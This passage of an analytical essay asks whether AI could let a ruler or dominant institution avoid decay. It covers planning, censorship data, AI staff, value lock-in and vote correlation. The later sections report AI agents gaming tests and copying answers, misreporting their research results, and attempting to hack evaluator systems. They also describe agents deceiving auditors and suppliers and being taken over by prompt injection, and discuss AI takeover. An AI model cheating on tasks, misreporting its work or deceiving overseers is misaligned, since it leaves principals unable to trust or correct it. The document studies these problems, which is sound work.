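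These trends fit the model, but chains may have grown partly because they could buy in bulk. The trends are also weak evidence about planning a whole economy. Schneier (2023) suggested in *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI* that central planning might no longer be less efficient than competition, and gave Walmart and Amazon as examples of large planned organisations that compete well. Mises had an answer to this a century ago. The market around Walmart helps it plan, because Walmart buys at market prices, watches what other shops do and loses customers when it guesses wrong.

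Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local. AI can fail in rare situations that it has little data on, though they think this problem will shrink. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to act by itself. Even machines cannot write contracts that cover every surprise. The law may require a human judge or pilot, and people may want one anyway. A government without rivals could change the law, but distance and surprises would still keep some decisions local. This need not weaken its control, just as the people who sent the rover still control it even though it makes its own decisions about rocks.

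Goldfarb's *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the model, points out that knowledge can also flow outward from headquarters. A restaurant owner who got headquarters' marketing and supply chain skills from AI might not need to join a chain. Goldfarb adds that this depends on many people having access to powerful AI. This is a good reply for an economy with several competing AI companies, but a dominant actor that controlled the only good AI could decide what the restaurant owner's version could do.

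### Knowledge that does not exist yet

Managers may stop learning if headquarters takes whatever they learn. Suppose AI copies everything the cafe manager knows, so that headquarters could open a rival cafe next door and leave her with nothing. Her α falls to zero, and the threshold for central ownership falls from 1.6 to 1. If λ is 1.2, headquarters should now own the cafes, but the manager learns less than before because her reward for an extra hour of learning has fallen from $16 to $12.

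This could cause a decline over time, because tastes change, the copied knowledge goes out of date, and nobody has much reason to replace it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves warn that people may invest less in their skills. Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar modelled a broader version of the problem in February 2026. In their model, people who make the effort to learn something also add a little to what everyone knows, so shared knowledge can shrink if AI advice is good enough to replace that effort. *AI Will Not End Human Knowledge*, an essay about their paper, objects that people also learn for reasons other than efficiency. AI could also do some of the learning itself, since a system that tracks sales can detect that iced coffee has become popular without being rewarded for it. The danger is therefore greatest for knowledge that AI still has to get from people.

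Economists in Hayek's tradition see a deeper obstacle. In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines cited Hayek in saying that central planning fails because useful knowledge is local and fleeting, not because planners lack intelligence. An economist who signs as DBx (2026) on the blog Cafe Hayek quoted the company approvingly and added that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. The newsletter essay *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* distinguishes knowledge from information and describes market outcomes as the result of people choosing and acting. On this view, some of the facts a planner needs do not exist until people make their choices. Demand for the iPhone, which Intel badly underestimated, may have been one such fact.

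The abacus comparison goes too far, because an abacus cannot watch a shop or predict what its customers will buy. Readers gave a more careful reply in the comments on a Cosmos Institute blog essay, which argued that a plan changes the economy the planner is trying to model. One reader agreed that this rules out planning everything, but said it doesn't rule out an economy far more centralised than today's. Another pointed out that people who start firms often had the idea while working at a large company that ignored it. AI might help the large company recognise good ideas sooner, but it would still have to try some ideas to find out whether they work, and a sole controller might not try enough.

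A dominant actor can also keep markets. The Tang government kept its salt monopoly while private merchants worked out where to sell the salt. A ruler could let people trade, learn from the prices and tax the proceeds, and keep direct control only of the army and the most powerful AI. How much rulers need to know also depends on their goals. Stocking shops with goods people want takes much more local knowledge than building as many warships as possible.

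AI also makes the economy harder to plan. *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) describes a future in which economic activity grows too quickly for regulators to track, while AI accountants make everyone's taxes more complicated. This scenario isn't evidence, but the cafe model shows why it matters. If AI lets headquarters handle ten times as many businesses but also creates ten times as many, *N* ÷ *K* stays the same and central ownership gets no easier. A controller could keep the best AI for itself and restrict everyone else's, which would keep the economy simple enough to follow but make it poorer.

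### When people hide what they know

More computing power helps a planner who has accurate data but cannot make sense of it. It helps much less when people have reasons to mislead the planner. If a cafe manager's targets rise with her output, as a Soviet factory's did, she will bake slowly to keep them down. A meter on her oven will accurately record what she bakes without showing that she could bake more.

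Fear creates the same problem for governments. A ruler who punishes criticism hears less of it, and so finds it harder to tell when people are angry. Political scientists call the effect on AI the authoritarian data problem, because AI trained on the writing of people who are afraid to speak openly learns little about what those people think. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) argues that censorship and propaganda in repressive countries affect AI built in democracies, while uncensored writing from democracies helps repressive governments train AI to find dissent.

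Eddie Yang tested part of this with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, and a model that a Chinese company used to judge how politically sensitive posts were. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) reports that training on more censored posts barely improved the censorship system, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people could write more freely, improved it significantly. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* also reports that accuracy fell as repression increased, especially during political crises, when a government most needs to know what people are saying.

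Foreign data cannot fully make up for the missing posts. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) explains that people in China use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear on Western sites, so companies still employ people to judge unclear cases. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, hopes that human inventiveness will stay ahead. I would not count on that, since newer language models were trained on far more text than the system Yang tested and are probably better at interpreting new puns. *The Party's AI* (2025), a report from the Australian think tank ASPI, describes AI as turning China's system of control into a precision instrument. But better AI would not recover opinions that people never express. A worldwide regime would be worse off than China, because no free country would be left to supply the missing data.

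A government's own propaganda can also get into its AI. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a public collection of training data for text that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. They found it in 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, and in 3 to 24% of those that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions. They then gave a small open model extra training on state-scripted news. After only 6,400 articles, it gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. Across 37 countries, commercial models also tended to describe a government more favourably in its own language if it controlled the media more tightly.

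If a ruler asked such a model what people thought of him, it might repeat his own slogans. His officials could remove some of the propaganda because they have the original scripts. They would have to search by wording, as the researchers did, since only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Buying a foreign model might not solve the problem. Fortune (2026) reports that American models sometimes behave as though authoritarian countries' political restrictions apply to users elsewhere.

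Officials can corrupt the data too. In 2022, local officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red in a Covid health app, which barred them from travelling, to stop them from protesting about their frozen deposits. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) uses this case to argue that AI hides a dictator's lack of knowledge without fixing it. Officials report whatever makes them look good, and the AI's output makes their reports look more reliable than they are.

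Anastasopoulos and Lian add that real opponents are so rare that false alarms will swamp any system looking for them. If ten people in a million are threats and the system is 99% accurate, it will flag nearly all ten, along with about 10,000 innocent people. Their claim that no amount of processing power can change this is too strong, because a second check that was also 99% accurate would cut the 10,000 to about 100, and a third would cut it to about one. AI could make such checks easy to run. But this calculation works only if the checks make unrelated mistakes, and repeated checks would not help against an opponent who knew what the system looked for and behaved normally every time.

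AI does better when people cannot easily change what it measures. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) describes research by economist David Yang and colleagues, who found that countries like China may have an inherent advantage in developing facial recognition. Loyal citizens and secret opponents both have to show their faces in the street, so cameras can help the police find a known dissident even if they don't help predict who will become one.

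A regime with bad information is easier to surprise, but it does not always lose control when surprised. A reader replied to Farrell that the Chinese Communist Party had ruled since 1949 without especially good data on public opinion. In Iran, millions of people protested in January 2026 despite AI street cameras, and the government survived by shooting people.

Repressive governments already run private opinion polls and accept petitions to get honest answers. AI could interview everyone in the country, but to answer honestly, people would have to believe that their answers would not be used against them. A ruler would find it hard to convince them of this when no court can make him keep his promise. Replacing officials with AI that reported faithfully would remove the officials' lies, but it would not make frightened citizens more willing to tell the truth.

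## Could AI remove disloyal staff, succession and drifting aims?

Human officials mislead their rulers, take bribes, put their own careers first and garble the orders they pass on. Officials and rulers also retire and die, and their replacements may want something different. Several writers have argued that AI could remove these causes of decay. Most have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any job at least as well and as cheaply as a person can.

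### Staff with no aims of their own

Size has advantages, and even a merger of two monopolies can leave both owners and customers better off. For example, the company from earlier faces demand of P = 20 − Q. If its only cost is a part that it buys from another monopolist, which makes the part for $10, the supplier does best by charging $15. The company then sells 2.5 units at $17.50, and the two firms together earn $18.75. If they merged and supplied the part internally at cost, they would sell 5 units at $15 and earn $25.

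Companies don't keep merging forever, partly because the law stops them and partly because large numbers of people are hard to coordinate. Suppose each employee produces $100,000 a year, and each pair of employees costs the company $10 a year in disputes, supervision and meetings. Someone who joins a staff of 10,000 adds 10,000 pairs, which cost $100,000 a year, as much as the new employee produces. The company should stop growing at about that size.

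Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that most of these costs come from people wanting different things. If every worker were an AGI trying to do what the chief executive wanted, the company could do without most of its audits and bonuses, and workers could ask each other for information and believe the answers. If nine tenths of the $10 came from differing aims, removing that part would raise the company's best size from 10,000 workers to 100,000. Dai saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run an entire economy. Nick Bostrom had made a similar argument in *Superintelligence*, and added that such an organisation would have no disgruntled employees for outsiders to bribe.

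The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied to Dai that loyal workers still have to know what to do. In the large companies where Shah had worked, the main difficulty was that the plan was too big and complicated for one employee to understand, rather than that people had conflicting aims. Dai answered that a company with loyal managers could run its divisions as separate businesses and coordinate them only when that was profitable. Shah came to agree that differing aims were the larger problem, but neither had any measurements. Shah also pointed out that a division might become the only maker of its product, which would leave the company nothing to compare it with. In the example, the remaining $1 per pair still limits the company's size.

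Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. One person cannot oversee 200,000 employees, but the copies could review every piece of code and answer every customer, and a central copy could absorb what they all learned. Orders would lose much less of their meaning than in Williamson's hierarchies, where they pass between people who know and want different things.

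Copying could also keep an organisation from getting worse with age. A human firm struggles to preserve the habits that made it successful because the people who have them leave. An AI firm could store a team that worked well and start it up again years later. In Millidge's account of decline, people who are better at winning promotions gradually replace an organisation's managers. This would not happen in an AI firm if the copies had no careers to pursue.

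Patel gives this picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right, and makes an important exception for shareholders. They would know as little as they do now, while the AI managers would know almost everything about the firm. The principal-agent problem would therefore get worse between the company and its owners, even as it disappeared inside the company.

A ruler with an AI staff would be in the shareholders' position. Human officials who cheat a ruler often have rivals who would gain by exposing them, but copies of one AI might have no reason to expose each other. If they were disloyal, the ruler might not find out until they acted together.

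### Minds that nobody has to replace

In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it feasible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen aim for millions of years. They say much less about how likely anyone is to build one.

Caplan thought succession was the main reason that totalitarian regimes softened, but the essay cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if people didn't age. Most dictators evidently lose power before old age kills them. Ending aging would matter more for a ruler who had no rivals and so was less likely to be removed. Suppose a ruler takes power at 50, would die of old age at 80 and has an 11% chance of losing power each year before that. The average reign would be about nine years, and ending aging would add only a few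 months. If the yearly risk were 1%, ending aging would lengthen the average reign from 26 years to 100.

Even without a cure for ageing, an institution run by AI could store its founder's mind, if somebody worked out how to copy a human brain into a computer. Otherwise it could store an AI that had spent a long time learning how the founders would decide difficult cases. A later government could ask the stored mind about a new technology, which it can't do with the people who wrote an old constitution.

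Two copies of the same human brain might fight over which of them got to be comfortable, because people want things for themselves. Patel's 30,000 copied managers would have the same problem if they inherited an executive's personal ambition. Copying therefore produces a united staff only if the original doesn't want things for itself.

Keeping a stored mind intact is relatively easy. A computer can hold several copies of the data and correct errors by restoring the version found in most of them. Each extra copy makes a lasting error much less likely, and storing copies far apart would also protect the data from a fire or an earthquake.

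An AI can still change through what it learns, even if error correction keeps its computer from ever making a mistake. People's aims change when they are hungry, grow old, face social pressure or hear a new argument. Designers might spare an AI the effects of hunger and age, but it would still have to take in new facts to do its job. New facts can also make an old order ambiguous. For example, an AI ordered to protect a country's citizens would have to decide whether a digital copy of a citizen counts as one.

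Forethought's essay suggests several ways to limit this kind of value drift. The institution could often reset its AI workers to a state it had already tested. For an important decision, it could start a fresh copy of the original mind, which would have had no time to drift, and tell it only what it needed to know. Research requires thinking about a subject for a long time, which leaves room for drift, so copies that had spent less time on the subject could check each new design. Several copies with slightly different backgrounds could also vote.

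### What a vote among copies is worth

Suppose each of 11 copies has a 10% chance of drifting, and the institution does whatever the majority wants. If the copies drift independently, the chance that at least six have drifted is

Σ C(11, *k*) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹¹⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 6 to 11,

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* copies out of 11. This comes to about 0.03%, or once in 3,400 votes. If the copies always drift together, the chance is 10%, and the other ten votes add nothing.

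Even a small shared risk removes most of the benefit. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something makes every copy drift at once, and the rest of each copy's 10% risk is independent. The majority then drifts about 1% of the time, more than thirty times as often as with full independence. Using a thousand copies would hardly help, because the 1% shared risk would remain.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a more general formula. If *N* voters are each right with probability *p*, and ρ is the average correlation between two voters, the variance of the share who are right is

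*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *N* × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

The variance shrinks towards zero as voters join if their votes are uncorrelated, but with a positive correlation ρ it never falls below *p*(1 − *p*)ρ. If ρ is 0.1, 11 copies give the same variance as 5.5 independent ones, and adding more copies can never reduce it below that of ten independent ones.

Keeping the copies apart would not make them independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence or learned to think the same way. Voting can sometimes make the result worse. If a clever argument had a 60% chance of persuading each copy, it would persuade a majority of 11 copies about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recommend using votes only to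 guard against drift that is effectively random.

Software experiments show how much independence one might get in practice. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of an anti-missile program without discussing it with each other. Every version passed more than 99% of a million tests, but versions failed on the same tests far more often than they would have by chance, with eight failing together on some tests.

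Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 for a single program to 131.

Copies of one AI system gain less from voting on answers than a mix of different systems does. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve AI models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model had written all five. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in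 *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models the same questions repeatedly and found that some wrong answers never varied. Larger models made these fixed mistakes about as often as smaller ones. However, when one model made a fixed mistake, a model from another company made the same fixed mistake in fewer than 10% of cases.

Different models can also share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models from one collection of 71 both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors overlapped. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 90% of the time.

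These were all mistakes about facts, law or code, so they are only indirect evidence about drifting aims. But copies of one AI share all their training, so it would be risky to assume that they drift independently. A controller could mix different AI systems instead, but systems with different training may have slightly different aims, which would bring back some of the conflicts that Dai hoped to remove.

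### Whether the aims are right at the start

Resets and votes preserve whatever aims the AI begins with, so those aims have to be the ones its owner intended. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare giving an AI the intended aims to writing a contract. Contracts don't cover every situation that might arise, and neither do the rewards designers use to train an AI.

Suppose a ferry company rewards an AI for cutting the cost per passenger, and the AI cancels the last boat of the night because it is usually half empty. A human manager might have run the boat anyway, knowing the owner wouldn't want to strand people. People fill many of the gaps in their contracts with shared norms like this one, and Hadfield and Koh treat it as an open question how to build AI that can do the same.

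They agree with Dai that AI might remove many of the limits on firm size, since designers could in principle create workers that don't shirk. But they add that people may find it hard to control systems whose aims they cannot read, and that AI workers may be able to cheat undetected. If so, the owner would have to pay for supervision again. Copying AI workers makes any gap in their instructions more serious, because every copy would make the same mistake and the errors would not average out.

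A staff with slightly wrong aims would serve its owner badly from the first day, but it need not get worse.

Forethought's essay argues that a dominant institution would find AI easier to align than a company with competitors would, because it could use AI no more capable than people, ban anything stronger and test for as long as it liked. The AI's aims would also only need to be approximately right. An AI assigned to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction could misjudge a few unusual cases and still stop the dangerous ones.

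This argument is reasonable for an institution that is already secure. But an organisation that became dominant by building AI faster than its rivals would start with systems built in a hurry, some of which might already have the wrong aims. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that if people deploy AGI widely before they know how to align it, the AI may well take over. The human controller would then lose power without any slow decay, and the AI might keep it for a very long time.

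### The cost of not learning

Methods that prevent drift can also prevent an AI from getting better at its job. Suppose an AI needs ten days to learn its job after each reset, and has a 0.01% chance of drifting each day. If its supervisors reset it every 100 days, it will spend a tenth of its time relearning the job and have about a 1% chance of drifting before each reset. If they reset it every 20 days, that chance falls to 0.2%, but the AI spends half its time relearning. They could avoid most of this relearning by resetting it to a tested copy that already knew the job, as long as the job didn't change much.

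An institution that feared drift enough could go further and keep its AI away from arguments that had unsettled earlier copies, forbid philosophical research, or halt technological progress so that new questions seldom came up. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, partly because it could choose to stagnate like this. They add that such an institution might fail to leave the planet before the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable.

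Trouble could come much sooner, for example from a crop disease that nobody had studied. An institution that stopped learning could keep its founders' aims exactly and still become more wasteful as conditions changed, as the American sugar quotas did. Without a rival or some other outside test, it might not notice the waste.

### The people who are still in charge

Dai imagines an AGI that serves one leader or a small, highly coordinated group. These people would still grow old, quarrel and change their minds. An AI that did whatever the leader currently wanted would carry out new wishes as faithfully as old ones, so the regime's aims could drift as far as the leader's did. The regime's aims might drift faster than they do now, because no officials would delay orders they thought foolish.

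The alternative is an AI that keeps serving the leader's original aims and refuses if he later wants something else. Forethought concedes in its essay that almost nobody may want to build an institution they could not change afterwards. That is a good reason to doubt that this kind of lock-in is likely, even if it is feasible. But a leader might first secure enough stability to protect himself for a few decades, then extend it gradually as he became surer of what he wanted.

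A group that shared control would also have to stay united. If seven people each commanded a seventh of the machines, a quarrel could split the state as completely as the civil wars in Bennett's simulation did. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their countrymen, but loyal machines would follow whichever of the seven they served. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that people who disagree could design an AI to pursue a compromise and give it the power to enforce that compromise. The seven would have to accept the compromise while each still had an army, and then give up the power to revise it, because their successors would otherwise inherit that power.

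## Do present AI systems make faithful officials?

Nobody has yet built machines as loyal as the ones in these arguments, but companies and governments already give work to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. Researchers have measured how often these agents cheat, whether they report truthfully on what they did, whose orders they follow and how good their work is.

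### Cheating on assigned work

Developers train agents largely by trial and error. The agent attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If an agent can get a high score without doing the work, it may learn to do that, which researchers call reward hacking. Soviet factories did something similar when they raised their output on paper by relabelling products.

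The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of AI risks on 1 December that includes tests for reward hacking. It pays for these tests itself but also does private testing for AI developers. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

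Even the lowest of these rates would matter in a large organisation. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents get chances to cheat many times a day in ordinary work. If an agent had 20 such chances a day, at a rate of 0.8% it would cheat about once every six days. A ministry with 10,000 such agents would have 1,600 cases a day, or more than 100,000 at Grok's rate.

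*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether nine agents cheat when tempted. Each task makes it clear that the agent should do its own work, but leaves a clue to the answer on the computer. In one, the agent has to work out from a photograph where it was taken, while data attached to the picture point to a file with the coordinates. An agent counts as cheating if it tries to read the file, but not if it only notices the clue. Average scores over ten kinds of task ranged from 11% for Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

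In both tests, Opus 5.5 was among the more honest models, and Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were among the least honest. The tests gave different cheating rates for each model, and the score for Opus 5.5 was nearly three times as high in CheatBench as in the other test. The rates depend on which temptations the researchers chose, so they are best read as a rough ranking.

Cheating rates also depend on the job. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2% of its board games but in every one of its office tasks, where it could copy a competitor's work for a client. GPT-6 Astra never looked for the existing solution when it had to repair software, but it always broke the rules on dull calculations such as factoring a large number by hand. An employer who had watched either agent do only one of these jobs would have badly misjudged it. Where a model always cheats, adding more copies of it would not provide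 an honest one to report the cheating. The rates also vary with the software around the model. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 42% of the time in its developer's own software and 97% of the time in a general-purpose alternative.

Telling agents not to cheat often reduced cheating considerably but did not reliably stop it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after a reminder to submit its own work. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a similar failure in a Chinese model. The security company Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code that it remembered from training, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. Someone who checked only the answers would have missed the violation, and training that rewarded those answers would have taught the model to ignore the rule.

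An agent can also break a rule it has just stated. Phan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to design a protein for a manager assessing its abilities. After seven of its designs failed, the model wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submission because using that work would misrepresent what the model could do, but it opened the colleague's file with its next command.

### What agents report about their work

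A ruler who can't watch every agent has to rely on their reports. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a research job and compared the models' reports with what the models had achieved. Each agent had 3,000 hours of specialised processor time to invent a better way of training AI models. The benchmark was a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen.

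Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% if one ignores that its method made training slower. Fable achieved no real improvement. Both then repeated nearly identical training runs until some scored well by luck. If luck varies the scores with a standard deviation of about one point, the best of 20 identical runs will on average score almost two points above the true level. In its notes, Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and Sol left its reruns out of its own. Both also made old ideas look new in their reports.

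Owen and Bye found the exaggerations in the agents' reports by checking the work themselves, which uses up some of the labour the agents were supposed to save. They could not tell how much of the exaggeration was deliberate and how much was confusion, but this makes little difference to someone relying on the reports.

Asking an AI agent whether it cheated is a poor substitute for checking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking puzzles with rules about which systems they may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat some of the time. When researchers questioned the models afterwards, they did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. In one puzzle that a setup mistake had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try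 to break into AISI's own systems. The attempt set off an alarm but did no damage.

Training can make agents more candid, at least in tests. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with the safety lab Apollo Research on models that deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to a task. Training the o3 model to read and reason about rules against this before acting cut the rate of this behaviour from 13% to 0.4%. A few serious failures remained, and the model may have behaved better partly because it recognised that it was in a test. In CheatBench, however, agents that said they suspected their honesty was being tested cheated no less than the rest.

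It is unclear whether newer systems are more honest. Phan and colleagues found that two models from 2025 cheated less than current ones, partly because they were worse at finding the clues. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that how developers train a model matters a lot. Gray Swan's low rates for the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models fit that conclusion. If it is right, a controller who cared about honesty could train agents to be more honest, but would need tests that the agents hadn't learned to pass.

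Supervisors can still catch a lot of misconduct by keeping records. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by a group that evaluates AI systems, includes 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. In five cases on the list, the agent took steps that might have fooled the user even on a closer look. Routine monitoring could have caught every case, because no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. This is only somewhat reassuring, since a list of known incidents can't include any that an agent managed to hide. Monitoring has also become harder, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains.

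An agent might also try to shape its successors. Apollo Research reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. A ruler might welcome this if the model had understood those goals correctly, but if it hadn't, the same reasoning could make the mistake harder to train away.

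### Whose orders?

A faithful official also has to know whom to obey. Agents read emails, invoices and web pages, and an outsider can hide instructions in any of them, an attack called prompt injection. iAfrica reports that in Gray Swan's tests, attackers who had up to 15 tries took control of Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

Corrupting an office this way is cheaper than bribery, because a hidden instruction costs almost nothing to write and may work on every copy of the same model. Even the 2.3% rate gives limited protection against a patient attacker, who would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in thirty independent attempts.

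The AI company Anthropic saw milder versions of this in Project Vend. In spring 2025, one of its Claude models ran a small self-service shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with help from a firm called Andon Labs. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic staff. They talked it into discounts and free goods, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to under $800.

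Later in 2025 Anthropic gave the shop newer models and better tools, and added a second agent as chief executive. The shop mostly stopped losing money, though only partly because of the chief executive. The chief executive sharply cut the number of discounts, but when the shopkeeper asked to be lenient with a customer, it agreed about eight times as often as it refused. Both agents were versions of Claude, so the chief executive probably shared many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses. Making the shopkeeper follow procedures, such as looking up costs before quoting a price, seems to have helped more than adding the chief executive.

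The *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar shop in its newsroom that year and lost more than $1,000. Reporters persuaded the agent to give away its stock, including a games console. When a chief executive agent was added to restore order, they used a forged document to convince the agents that the board had suspended it. A human shopkeeper would probably have checked whether the document was real. Journalists trying to break a shop are harsher than most customers, but a government's opponents would try at least as hard.

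More capable agents can bargain better and still be dishonest. In February 2026 Andon Labs described a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a vending business and was told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It made more money than earlier models, but it also promised a customer a refund that it never paid, lied to suppliers and agreed on prices with its competitors. It served its owner's stated aim well, and the people it cheated were all outsiders.

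### Brilliant and unreliable

An honest, obedient official is of limited use if its work is poor. AI systems have solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, but they are less dependable at office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including the successors to both, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

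IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the best AI agents now do passable work on about a fifth of a set of freelance jobs, up from 2.5% a year earlier. Poor work may therefore be temporary, but dishonesty could persist, and a more skilled agent that still cheats will probably be harder to catch.

### Dishonesty on command

Agents that always obeyed would end some kinds of corruption and make others easier. Nils Köbis and colleagues studied part of this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). In some of their experiments, people reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported it themselves. When they could have a machine report it and get the extra money by telling it to favour profit over accuracy, without telling it to lie, about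 12 to 16% were honest.

Köbis and colleagues also gave human and machine agents plainly dishonest instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible, people did so roughly 25 to 40% of the time, and AI models roughly 60 to 95% of the time. Forbidding the specific kind of cheating reduced the models' compliance more than a general appeal to honesty did, but usually did not end it. The models were from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often. The stakes were also small, so the exact rates are weak evidence of what officials would do for a dictator.

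The gap would matter more for a scheme that needs several people. Suppose a ruler wants to send public money to a relative, and three officials have to approve the payment. If each has an independent 40% chance of agreeing, all three will agree about 6% of the time. If the officials are machines that each agree 95% of the time, all three will agree about 86% of the time, or closer to 95% if they are copies that make the same choice. A ruler who relies on human officials can get round refusals by dismissing people until he finds three who will cooperate, as many rulers have done, but that takes time, and each person he dismisses knows about the scheme.

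The same machines would have no use for bribes and no relatives to favor. Theft by junior officials could therefore almost disappear, while theft by the person at the top became easier. For example, if junior officials steal $60 million a year and the leader steals $10 million, machines that ended the junior officials' theft but let the leader take $100 million would raise total theft from $70 million to $100 million. That would hurt a company's shareholders, but it would not be decay from the viewpoint of a dictator who governs to get rich.

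Agents may also deceive outsiders to achieve a goal, even when no one has ordered them to. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 would submit false measurements to auditors to avoid regulatory violations, though it deceived less often than o3. The goals in GPT-5's instructions strongly affected how deceptive it was. A regulator checking a dominant company might get worse information from such an agent than from a human employee who feared prison.

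### A minister for procurement

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement. It had previously helped people use the government's website. Rama promised that public tenders would become completely free of corruption. That December, a court ordered house arrest for the director and deputy director of the state agency that had developed Diella, on suspicion of rigging tenders.

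The suspicions concerned people at the agency, so they are not evidence that Diella chose badly. They show why replacing the official who picks the winner may not be enough. Somebody still decides what the government needs, writes the requirements and maintains the software. Officials who want a friend's company to win can require a truck that only that company makes, and software that applies the requirements faithfully will then award it the contract.

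AI has a better record, at least in simulations, as a tool for auditors. Elliott Ash, Sergio Galletta and Tommaso Giommoni trained a model to detect spending patterns associated with corruption, using the budgets of Brazilian towns whose accounts federal auditors had already examined. They estimated that auditors who followed the model's predictions would have found almost twice as many corrupt towns as auditors who chose the same number of towns by lottery.

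Real gains would probably be smaller after a few years, because mayors who worked out which budget items attracted auditors could move the money elsewhere. Mayors can't evade random audits this way, so auditors could keep some to find new tricks and retrain the model on them. The tool also helps only if its owner wants to find the corruption, since a ruler could use the same list to decide which allies to warn.

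### Advisers who agree

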